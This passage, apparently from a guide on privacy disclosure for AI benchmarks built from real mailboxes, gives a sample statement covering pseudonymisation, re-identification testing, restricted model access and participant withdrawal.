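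| "The data are anonymous" | The same analysis for everyone who could obtain the data, including the participants' friends |

The EDPB objects to calling data "de-identified", as well as "anonymous", when people are still identifiable. "Pseudonymised" is usually accurate for masked mailboxes, but a builder should still explain which values were replaced and which were not.

A statement for the 42 mailboxes might read as follows, with invented figures:

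> This benchmark contains the mailboxes of 42 adults who agreed to take part. The messages also contain information about other people, most of whom we did not ask for consent. We replaced names, email addresses, phone numbers, employers and towns with invented substitutes, and moved all dates by whole weeks. We rewrote or removed 3,100 passages that seemed likely to identify someone. The remaining text is real. To check our process, we planted 200 invented identifiers in a sample of messages. Our software and reviewers found 188, and most of the 12 they missed were descriptions of someone's job. In September 2026, three testers with web search and AI agents spent 160 hours trying to name the participants and identified one, from a remark about a hobby. We changed that message and looked for similar ones. A second team then spent 150 hours and identified nobody. When we also gave this team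 lists of what the colleagues of ten participants know about them, it found seven of the ten mailboxes. People who know a participant can probably recognise the mailbox, and strangers with better tools may succeed where our testers failed. We have not tested whether correspondents are identifiable. We do not call these data anonymous or de-identified, and we treat them as personal data under the GDPR. We do not distribute the mailboxes. We test open-weight models on our own computers, and remote models only if the provider agrees in writing not to keep the messages or train on them. We publish overall scores and 42 wholly invented mailboxes that anyone may download. Participants can withdraw at any time, and correspondents can ask us to remove messages about them. We will delete the material from our copies and from all later tests, but we cannot change scores that we have already published.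 We will repeat the identification tests by March 2027, or earlier if a much stronger AI agent becomes available.
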